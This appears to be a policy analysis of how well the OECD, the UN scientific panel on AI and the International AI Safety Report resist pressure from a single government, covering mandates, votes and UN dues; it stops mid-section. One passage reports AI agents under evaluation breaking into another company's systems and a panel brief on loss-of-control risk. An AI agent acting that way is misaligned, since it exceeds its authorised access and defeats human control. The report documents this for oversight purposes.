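# International organizations as politically insulated homes for AI safety science: the OECD, the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

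## What the three bodies do and what political insulation means

AI safety science is the study of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards work. Companies and universities do much of it. Since late 2023, several governments have also run publicly funded institutes whose staff test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each national institute answers to one government, so its work can change when that government changes its mind or loses an election. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's duties include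 guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

Neither government closed its institute. Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, and the American centre kept the job of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In each country, one minister could change an institute's purpose by announcing it, and the two cases are better evidence of that power than of damage to the institutes.

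An international body answers to many governments, which should make it harder for any one of them to redirect. Three international efforts now cover part of AI safety science: the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). Nobody designed them to protect threatened national work, and they differ considerably in age, legal form and purpose.

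### The three bodies

The OECD, the oldest of the three, is a treaty organization in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich. Since 1961 it has supplied its members with statistics and policy advice on subjects from taxation to schools, and AI is a small part of its work. In May 2019 its Council, where every member government has a seat, adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which most people call the AI Principles. It sets out five values for AI systems to respect, among them safety, transparency and accountability, and gives governments five pieces of advice. The Principles are not legally binding. Several countries outside the OECD have also signed up to them. The member governments revised the text in May 2024, partly because of the arrival of generative AI.

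The OECD has supplemented its AI Principles with projects that deal more directly with safety. Its AI Incidents Monitor, online since November 2023, uses software to collect news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and sort them by type. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Canada and France had launched in 2020 to support applied projects by expert working groups. The merger brought countries such as India, which is not an OECD member, into the OECD's AI work on an equal footing. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI, based on a code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, had agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Participation is voluntary, and companies report on their own practices by answering a common set of questions about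 how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, and the first appeared in April 2025.

The Safety Report is hardly a legal body, since no treaty or statute established it. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The nearest thing to a constitution is a short set of rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which makes the chair responsible for the report and provides for an advisory panel of experts whom governments nominate. Those rules covered only the two editions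 of the first report, with a review to follow before any further ones.

Bengio's team published an interim report by 75 experts, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Two shorter updates came out that autumn, the second being the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November. The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), shortly before a summit in India. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) records that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser for that edition. The United States had sent a Department of Commerce official to the interim report's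 advisory panel, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the 2026 edition. These publications all cover only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and none makes policy recommendations.

The British government has promised to provide the staff support until the participating countries agree on a "suitable long-term international home". It named talks under the UN's digital agreements and in the network of national AI safety institutes as places where they might agree on one.

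The Panel is the youngest of the three bodies and is backed by the most countries. UN member states promised such a body in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes it as a standing UN mechanism, unlike the temporary advisory group that proposed it. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts in February 2026, and at their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for a government or an employer.

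The Assembly asked the Panel for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The Panel may also write briefs on subjects it chooses and update the Assembly up to twice a year. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that the Assembly set up in the same resolution. The members published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after their first meeting. The report covers seven domains, from the trajectory of the technology to human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026, in an unedited advance version. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke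 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The three projects are formally separate, but some of the same people work on them. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs another. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the Panel's staff, was the UN's nominee on the advisory panel of the Safety Report's interim edition, and the OECD has a nominee there too. The overlap could help in a crisis, since an expert forced out of one project for political reasons would already have standing in another. But a government with a grievance against a few prominent scientists would also find them in more than one project.

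### Reviewing research and testing models

A scientific assessment gathers and weighs existing research without running new tests. A model evaluation directly tests an AI system's capabilities or safeguards, which requires access to the system. None of the three bodies does model evaluation. The Panel and the Safety Report do only scientific assessment. The OECD's analysts also review research, but its incident monitor and collection of company reports provide raw material for others' assessments.

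The national institutes test AI models themselves. A British minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The American centre's remit includes much of the same work, from unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities to searches for backdoors in foreign systems. So even if the Panel or the Safety Report were completely insulated from politics, it could not replace a national institute. If a government shut its institute, the international assessors could record the loss and keep citing the old results, but they could not rerun the tests. To do that they would need laboratories, specialist staff and agreements with developers, and the agreements may be the hardest to get. The interim Safety Report found that companies often do not give independent auditors the direct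 access or the information that a rigorous assessment requires.

Assessment is still worth protecting. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident shows how quickly such a body can turn scattered evidence into a public judgement. In the same summer as the incident, its members examined what was known about the break-in alongside wider research on AI agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) concludes that stopping this one incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably keep such agents under control, though it does not predict a severe loss of control. Such a statement is awkward for a government that does not want to hear it, because it comes from 40 people appointed by the General Assembly.

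### A test of political insulation

A body is politically insulated to the extent that no single government, after a change of policy, can stop it, cut off its funding, replace its people or rewrite its findings. We can assess this by supposing that a particular government, G, has turned against the body and asking what G could do alone.

1. Can G end the mandate? A mandate is the formal decision that lays down what a body is to do, for how long and within what limits. Expiry dates count here as well as powers of repeal, because a government that cannot abolish a body may still be able to block its renewal.
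2. Can G cut the money? Assessed contributions are membership dues that a state owes under an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are money or staff that a state or foundation gives by choice and may stop giving. A donor who attaches the condition that its money go only to a named project is earmarking it, and earmarking gives the donor a say over the programme as well as over the total.
3. Can G replace the people? This covers the experts who put their names to the findings and also the secretariat, the permanent staff who organize the work, handle the money and support the experts.
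4. Can G change the text? The strongest form of this power is line-by-line approval, a procedure in which governments must agree on each sentence of a report's summary before publication. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works this way.
5. Can G withhold the evidence? A government can close the institute whose tests the assessors cite, or classify the results. It can also lean on companies in its territory to share less.
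6. Can G damage the body by leaving? A departing member takes its dues, its experts and its endorsement with it, and the remaining members may wonder whether the findings still matter.

The test includes the condition "acting alone" because almost any international body would fall if all its members wanted it gone, and nobody should expect a design that prevents this. The test therefore concerns a change of policy in one capital. The answers come in degrees. G can do some things at once by its own decision, some only when a deadline arrives, and some only after persuading other governments.

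The answers depend heavily on which government G is. Britain provides the Safety Report's secretariat, so a hostile British government could harm the report in ways that Chile, which nominates an adviser, could not. The most informative test for each body is therefore the government best placed to hurt it. Averaging the six answers would be a mistake, because a body that is safe on five counts can still close for lack of money, and a body may survive an open route if another donor or host is ready to step in.

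The American centre gives a baseline that an international body could improve on without being invulnerable. Taking the US government as G, the Secretary of Commerce answered the first question in June 2025 by rewriting the centre's remit. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays. That move may answer the third question. The report relies on an unnamed White House official. If the report is right, the same government will have changed both the purpose and the leadership of its institute within about sixteen months.

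The test does not measure independence from the AI industry. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Panel has yet to demonstrate independence from either industry or states. The test also does not measure influence, because governments can leave a body entirely alone when they have stopped reading its work.

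### Independence on paper and in practice

Each of the six questions has a written answer and a practical one. The written rules establish a body's independence on paper by specifying who decides what. Its independence in practice depends on how far those rules hold when a powerful government dislikes a finding, which only an actual dispute can show.

On paper, the Panel is well insulated from politics. Its members disclose their interests and serve as individuals, its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. But *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reports that governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles and settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. It also reports that member states did not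 want to place the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and looked instead to a working group spanning many UN agencies. Yet the Office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies alongside. This may be harmless, but it shows that governments' wishes during negotiations are a poor guide to who ends up in charge.

Tucker and colleagues make the same point from outside. They note that the Panel's first report names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of interest by individual members. They add that none of this is evidence of capture, which is fair, since the missing disclosures prevent readers from checking a safeguard yet don't show whether anyone has abused the gap. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism is unlikely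 to reflect opposition to the Panel itself.

Nearly the opposite is true of the Safety Report, which has little written protection, only a few pages of procedure published by one government, but a good record so far. Bengio wrote in the interim edition that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and the 2026 edition repeats that the experts had full discretion over the content. Both accounts come from participants, who have reason to give them. Still, the project has published an interim report and two full ones, and it continued through a change of governing party in Britain in July 2024 and without American backing in 2026. The Panel has produced only one preliminary report and one brief, so there is much less evidence of how it works in practice.

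### Why states grant discretion and keep some control

Political scientists use a model from economics to explain why governments create bodies that can embarrass them. In the model, a principal hands a task to an agent, as a client does with a lawyer. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, applies it to states and the organizations they set up. The book defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can take back. States delegate when they expect to benefit. An agent can build expertise that no single member would pay for, help governments that disagree reach a common decision, and make a commitment believable because the government that made it no longer controls the outcome.

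Credibility is the most important thing a scientific body gains from political insulation. The Chinese government treats a review of AI risks from Washington as an American position, and the US government likewise treats one from Beijing as a Chinese position. The Safety Report's interim edition had advisers from China, the United States, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and it was valuable to each of those governments only if they believed that none of the others had written it. If the sponsors dictated the content, they would destroy the credibility they were paying for.

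The same reasoning leads Hawkins and his co-authors to expect that states will keep some control over the agent. An agent has its own interests and opinions, and may use its freedom in ways its principals dislike, which the literature calls agency slack. Academics, though not governments, have already made complaints of this sort about the Panel. Tucker and colleagues ask why its first report gives so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but a government with less goodwill could make the same observation and draw a harsher conclusion. If governments cannot redirect a body, they also cannot correct it.

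Principals have several ways to limit slack. They can write narrow rules, require regular reports, screen the people they appoint, set one agent to check another, and punish by cutting budgets or taking the authority back. Most of the six questions correspond to one or more of these methods. The exception is the question about evidence, where the general theory has less to offer because most international organizations don't need access to a handful of companies' products to learn about their subject.

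The mandates already include some controls. The Panel may not deal with military AI or tell governments what policies to adopt, and the Safety Report's rules also forbid policy recommendations. According to Mila, the Panel's co-chairs defend the restriction as a way to keep the work strictly evidence-based and out of politics. It can be both a control and a protection, because a rule that keeps scientists away from the questions governments care about most also gives governments fewer reasons to attack them.

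A state's ability to use these controls alone depends on how the principals are organized. When many states form a collective principal, they must agree among themselves before they can give the agent new orders, and their disagreements give the agent more freedom to act on its own. This is the main theoretical reason to expect an international body to outlast a change of government in one member. The protection weakens when a state also deals with the body separately, as a donor, host or supplier of staff, because it can withdraw that support without anyone's consent.

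Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, in *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), measured such differences by comparing the founding agreements of regional economic organizations, including their rules for taking decisions and the powers they gave the secretariat. Their approach treats independence as a matter of degree, which suits the six questions well, but it covers an organization's design and not how it operates in practice. A state that holds a control in reserve may never need to use it, either because the agent's findings have not yet harmed the state's interests or because the agent has learned what to avoid. A lack of visible interference is therefore weak evidence of insulation, and it makes sense to look first at the terms on which states granted the agent its authority.

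## Who can create, renew or end each mandate

### Resolution 79/325

Of the three bodies, the Panel has the clearest terms, set out in the four pages of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A government with doubts can let a resolution pass and voice them afterwards, so consensus is weaker evidence of support than a unanimous vote.

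The United States let the Panel through without asking for a recorded vote, although it was willing to stand alone on a minor matter that same morning. Its delegate demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the UN's account.

The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may tell governments how well a safeguard works but may not tell them to require it. The members present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so their deadline depends on when diplomats schedule that meeting. In 2026 they published it days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) noted, and they called it preliminary. The second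 Dialogue is in May 2027, which leaves them about ten months to produce the next report.

Negotiators tightened the Panel's restriction to non-military AI during drafting. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June 2025, mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that gave rise to the Panel. By 17 July, a later UN draft applied the restriction to the Panel's own activities, and the resolution kept that wording. The resolution doesn't define "military purposes" or name anyone to settle disputes about them. This matters for safety science because much of what it studies, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, also interests armies. A government that disliked a brief on such a subject could claim that the Panel had exceeded its mandate, and the resulting dispute would be political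 from the start.

Only the Assembly can change these terms, and the resolution gives no single state a special role. It also requires the UN to support the Panel within existing resources, which gives donors influence over the Panel that they don't have under the voting rules.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

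The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the experts had not been selected transparently.

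AP also reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. According to the UN's summary of the debate, few speakers directly addressed the charge of overreach. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for international rules that include poorer states. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, asked the experts to protect their independence. Britain wanted the experts to agree on how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those rules. Ukraine, whose complaint was narrower than the American one, supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

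"Overreach" is hard to defend as a description of the Panel's powers. The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, as it stresses in its FAQ. The objection is stronger against the Dialogue, which the same resolution created. In 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Spain, which had led the negotiations together with Costa Rica, told the Assembly in February that AI needs governance frameworks that no state can build alone. The American government could reasonably conclude that some of the Panel's supporters want its science to lead to common rules, even though the Panel cannot recommend any.

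### How the Assembly decides

Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, most resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions", including peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members, need a two-thirds majority. A state that abstains does not count as voting.

In February, 117 states voted to appoint the experts, and only the United States and one ally voted against. Sixty votes would have been enough to appoint them, or 80 under the two-thirds rule. To defeat the list by simple majority, the United States would have had to persuade 58 of the supporters to vote against it. Persuading them to abstain would have been much less effective, since the list would still have passed with three votes in favour. Another 72 members cast no vote, and a determined campaign might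 have won some of them over.

A state can also lose its vote under Article 19 of the Charter if its unpaid dues equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. A large member that withheld its dues to punish the UN could therefore end up without a vote on the Panel's future.

### Two dates at which the Panel is exposed

Paragraph 12 of the resolution says that the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. According to the Panel's FAQ, that review is expected to coincide with the New York Dialogue. But the 82nd session opens in September 2027, so the Dialogue, in May, should come first. That order fits the resolution's plan for the Dialogue's discussions to feed into the review.

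The resolution has no expiry date and uses the word "may", so on the plainest reading the Panel continues if the Assembly reviews the Compact and decides nothing about the Panel. Opponents would then need a majority to close it. A hostile government could still argue that the Panel had lost its authority without a fresh decision, because the clause about "continuation" suggests that one was expected. That argument would probably fail in the Assembly, where the Panel has many supporters, but it could give a donor or an agency an excuse to stop helping.

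The members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and this time inaction would hurt the Panel. The resolution does not provide for experts to stay on until their successors are appointed, or set out how the Assembly should fill the seats again. If the Assembly has not appointed anyone by that date, the Panel will still exist in law but will have no members to write its reports. Supporters will need a new list and, if one state objects again, another majority. The next American president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks before the terms expire. The present administration could oppose the list throughout the selection period and leave office before the vote, or a successor with different views could inherit its instructions to the delegation in New York.

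At either date, the mandate is more likely to be narrowed than defeated outright. UN diplomats like consensus, and several said in February that they regretted losing it. A hostile government can offer to restore consensus in exchange for an extra restriction, such as a wider definition of military AI or a ban on briefs about single companies. That offer is less valuable now because the United States already called a vote in February and lost heavily.

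### The American position since September 2026

Washington's objection and tone have not changed much. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, the word that President Trump now prefers to AI. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* (2026), he accepted international dialogue so long as it did not turn into global governance, and urged other countries to write their own laws. He had said almost the same in New Delhi in February, when Common Dreams quoted him as totally rejecting "global governance of AI". The reported parts of the September speech do not mention the Panel. So there is no public sign that Washington has dropped its objection or begun a campaign to close the Panel in 2027.

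The American government cooperates on AI in smaller groups. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents among the main developments of that September. But the United States has rejected broader proposals from allies as well as from the UN. In February Lovelace had promised support for "like-minded nations working together" on AI, yet that autumn the United States refused to join the other six G7 members in a statement on testing advanced models. The refusal suggests that the American objection extends beyond the UN to most shared oversight of AI.

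### The OECD's rule of mutual agreement

At the OECD, one government can block a decision by objecting to it, which the United States could not do in the Assembly. The organization's founding Convention, signed in 1960, requires the mutual agreement of all members for decisions and recommendations, unless they have unanimously agreed on another method for special cases. Each member has one vote. If a member abstains, the others can go ahead, and the decision applies only to them.

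The OECD Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. It rarely holds formal votes and takes decisions by consensus, according to the OECD's own description. Officials from national ministries discuss projects in more than 300 committees and expert groups before the Council sees them. The Digital Policy Committee is mainly responsible for the AI work.

OECD members have several chances to object when projects are chosen. Each committee drafts a preliminary programme of work and a budget, in line with priorities that member governments have discussed. The Council then adopts a programme for the whole organization, which covers two years under the OECD's financial regulations. The current programme covers 2025 and 2026, so members agreed to it before the US government changed in January 2025. The programme for 2027 and 2028 will be the first that the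 Trump administration can shape from the beginning.

If a member wants the OECD to stop tracking AI incidents, its officials can object when the committee ranks its projects, and its ambassador can withhold agreement in the Council. But vetoing the whole programme would also block funding for the statistics and tax work that the member values, so it would be easier to ask for something smaller. The committee might agree to drop a category of incident or describe the monitor as a pilot, and other members might accept the change to get the rest of the programme through. Recent reforms have added quieter ways to apply pressure. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026) describes stronger central guidance on priorities, new funds for projects that members have agreed on, and a revised review in which national officials report how useful they find the organization's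 work.

There is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of one member stopping an OECD project on AI. Such cases could go unnoticed, because committees do most of their bargaining in private and projects dropped at the draft stage leave little public record. The publicly known failures to agree concern ministers' statements. In June 2025 Costa Rica, which chaired the annual ministerial meeting, issued a statement in its own name because the members had no unanimous text. A news report reposted by Todaii News discussed the failure in the context of the Trump administration's America First policy. Ministers again failed to agree in June 2026. ABC Color's *OCDE afirma conflicto en Oriente Medio frenará el crecimiento mundial* (2026) reports that Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, played down the failure and said that members still had legitimate differences over trade and industrial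 policy, but it does not name an objector.

The same 2026 meeting adopted a legal instrument on the responsible use of quantum technology, and the OECD presented new tools to guide AI regulation, so the trade dispute had not spread to technical work. This is the best recent evidence that the OECD's AI projects can continue during a political dispute, though a dispute about AI would have been a better test.

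The closest example of a dispute about AI comes from the G7, whose member countries all belong to the OECD. France, which held the presidency in 2026, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States had asked the others to wait for its own assessment and would not join a common statement. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. After a ministers' meeting on 20 October, France published a summary on its own authority and planned to try again in December. The United States therefore prevented a joint commitment that the six other members were ready to make, but it could not stop them from working together without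 it, and France said it would pursue the idea in Europe.

### The Safety Report's lack of a legal mandate

The Safety Report is based on the political agreement at Bletchley and a commission from the British government. It has no resolution or convention behind it, so no body of states has to vote to renew it. Most hostile governments therefore have no formal way to stop it, but no formal decision obliges anyone to continue it either.

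The United States declined to endorse the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The project lost a prominent supporter, but the report was still published because publication did not depend on any government's endorsement.

Britain's 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report covered only the first report, and everything since then has depended on Britain's willingness to continue. It has promised staff support until the participating countries find a long-term home for the report, but that promise is only a policy, which a minister could withdraw as easily as another renamed the AI Safety Institute. No law would stop Bengio and his colleagues from continuing with another sponsor, but they would have to find one quickly, and governments would have to decide whether the result was still the report they had commissioned at Bletchley.

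The next summit in the series is due in Geneva in 2027 and would be the natural occasion for a third full report, as the Paris summit was for the first. The participating governments do not appear to have announced a decision to produce one or settled where it would fit in the Swiss programme. They have also not agreed on the permanent home that Britain has in mind for the report. Any government in those talks can prolong them, but delay leaves the report with Britain, which does little harm while Britain still supports it. A greater danger may be a supportive government that is short of money. It could point out that the Panel now reviews much of the same research, with the same scientist as co-chair, and present ending the Safety Report as a way to avoid duplication.

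### Does majority voting protect better than consensus?

The United States failed to stop the appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026, but it blocked the G7 statement that autumn. Its view of international work on AI was much the same both times, and different decision rules explain a good part of the difference in outcome. It also mattered that the French plan asked governments to take part in a new group, whereas the Panel could go ahead without American help.

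The Global Environment Outlook, a UN report, normally comes with a summary for policymakers that governments have to agree on. For the seventh edition, the work of 287 scientists from 82 countries, the United States missed the earlier sessions, then joined by teleconference at the end and objected to most of it. Other countries objected too, and the report came out without a summary for the first time, as e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* recounts. Being part of the UN did not protect that summary. The Panel had an advantage in February because its supporters could settle the matter by a vote, without needing every government to agree.

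Once a body or rule exists, a consensus requirement protects it. The OECD's AI Principles have no expiry date, and the Council would need mutual agreement to repeal them, so one member could block repeal even if the other 37 wanted it. In the Assembly, a majority could close the Panel at any meeting. The developing countries' bloc has 134 members, more than two thirds of the Assembly, according to Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc in negotiations on AI and now writes for CFR. During the negotiations the bloc wanted governments to help guide the Panel, and in February China urged the experts to treat helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue. If the bloc decided in 2027 that the Panel had spent too much time on frontier risks, it could rewrite the mandate over the objections of every rich country. Such a large and varied group seldom acts as one, and the test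 of political insulation concerns a government acting alone, but a government that could lead the bloc would threaten the Panel far more than the United States has.

The claim is therefore right about decisions that a body needs in order to keep going, such as appointing members or approving the next programme, where majority voting protects better against a single hostile state. Consensus is safer when the decision is whether to abolish something permanent. The Panel needs a favourable vote in 2029, while the OECD's projects need agreement every two years, so the Panel is better protected in this respect. The table gives the number of governments involved, using the February 2026 turnout for the Panel.

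| Body | To start the work | To block it | To end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 60 of 119 voting, or no request for a vote | 60 of 119 voting | 60 of 119 voting to close it; from February 2029, the same 60 voting against new members would leave it empty |
| OECD | All 38 members, except any that abstain | 1 | 1 to keep a project out of the next two-year programme; all 38, except any that abstain, to repeal the AI Principles |
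| The Safety Report | 1 willing host, although 30 nations agreed to the original plan | 1, if it is Britain; no other government can do it alone | 1, if it is Britain, unless another sponsor takes over |

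## Who pays for each body

A majority in the General Assembly can keep the Panel in existence but cannot make anyone pay for it. Nearly three quarters of the UN's money comes from voluntary contributions, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and governments increasingly earmark it. Members are legally bound to pay their dues, known as assessed contributions, but the UN's experience in 2026 suggests that this funding is secure only while the largest members choose to pay.

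### How the UN works out each country's dues

Every three years the UN General Assembly adopts a scale that sets the percentage of the regular budget each member pays. This budget covers the UN's permanent staff, meetings and everyday work, and for 2026 it came to $3.45 billion. Peacekeeping has a separate budget and scale. The Assembly set the criteria for the 2025 to 2027 regular budget scale in resolution 79/249, and the calculation goes roughly as follows.

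1. The UN takes each country's gross national income, which is the total income of its residents, and converts it into dollars, normally at market exchange rates. It uses averages over three years and over six, so that one unusual year does not distort the result.
2. It subtracts an allowance for the foreign debt of poorer countries.
3. It gives a discount to any country whose income per person is below the world average. The discount is 80% of the gap, so a country at half the average has 40% taken off the income that counts. Richer members make up the difference.
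4. It applies a floor of 0.001% and a ceiling of 22%, with a lower ceiling for the least developed countries.

Only the United States reaches the UN's 22% ceiling, and it would owe more without the cap. China's share is 20%, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts Japan's at 6.9% and Germany's at 5.6%. The American bill for 2026 was $767 million and China's was about $635 million, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026).

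The UN members that pay the least owe less than $40,000 each and have the same vote as the United States, as Schaefer (2026), a critic of the system, noted in written testimony to the US House of Representatives. He added that the American bill, including peacekeeping, exceeds those of 184 other countries combined. Schaefer considers this unfair to the United States, but the concentration is also a danger to the UN, since two of its 193 members owe 42% of the regular budget.

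The current scale expires at the end of 2027, so members will have to agree on the next one during the same Assembly session in which they review the Global Digital Compact and may reconsider the Panel. The two negotiations are not formally connected, but a large payer could offer concessions in one to get what it wants in the other.

### The cash crisis of 2026

The UN spends money all year but can only spend what its members have paid. It bills them at the start of the year and asks for payment within 30 days, but only 55 members met that deadline in 2026. A member can cause serious trouble just by paying a large bill late, because officials then draw on reserves, leave posts empty and delay payments to suppliers.

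The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to member governments that the UN had managed unpaid dues before but that this situation was "categorically different" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The US then paid about $160 million. On 30 April it still owed the regular budget $2.037 billion, or 73% of all members' unpaid dues, according to US Congressional Research Service figures reported by Legis1, a news service covering Congress.

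By July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the regular budget to run out of cash at the end of August. He told journalists that he would save the September meeting of world leaders in New York by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

The UN's own rules caused part of the trouble. For about 75 years, the UN had to credit members for money unspent at the end of a budget period, even if it was unspent because members had never paid it. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026), a reposted UN News story, quotes a description of the rule as "Kafkaesque". On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), Ramanathan compared the new rule to getting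 a damaged boat as far as the coast for repairs.

The UN's cash shortage eased in September, when the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and China paid $641.4 million, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The two payments equalled about 40% of the year's regular budget. By 30 September, the American debt to the regular budget had fallen to $1.31 billion, and the country owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). In October, India's delegate told the General Assembly's budget committee that unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member owed more than 90% of the arrears.

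By late autumn the UN could pay its bills again, but it had lost 3,116 posts and was no less dependent on member states' dues. Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2% below the approved 2026 level. In allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026), he warned that savings could not make up for unpaid dues. The UN's finances had improved mostly because two governments made late payments, and either could pay late again in 2027.

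### What a non-payer risks

The only automatic penalty for unpaid UN dues is the loss of a member's General Assembly vote, which Article 19 of the Charter imposes once arrears reach two full years of dues. Venezuela had lost its vote by January 2026, when it owed $38 million.

The United States may have come close to the same point. On Schaefer's figures, its dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets together are about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly $4.4 billion over two years. Its arrears on 30 September were $4.26 billion. Without the September payments, which included $102 million for peacekeeping, they would have been almost $5.1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the UN uses the exact bills for the two preceding years, but it suggests that Washington had a practical reason to pay something in 2026.

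Still, the penalty does little to protect the Panel. The United States could not block the appointment of the Panel's experts with its vote in February, so it would give up very little by losing its right to vote. A government in that position can apply much more pressure by withholding money than by voting.

### Why the Panel gains little from the dues

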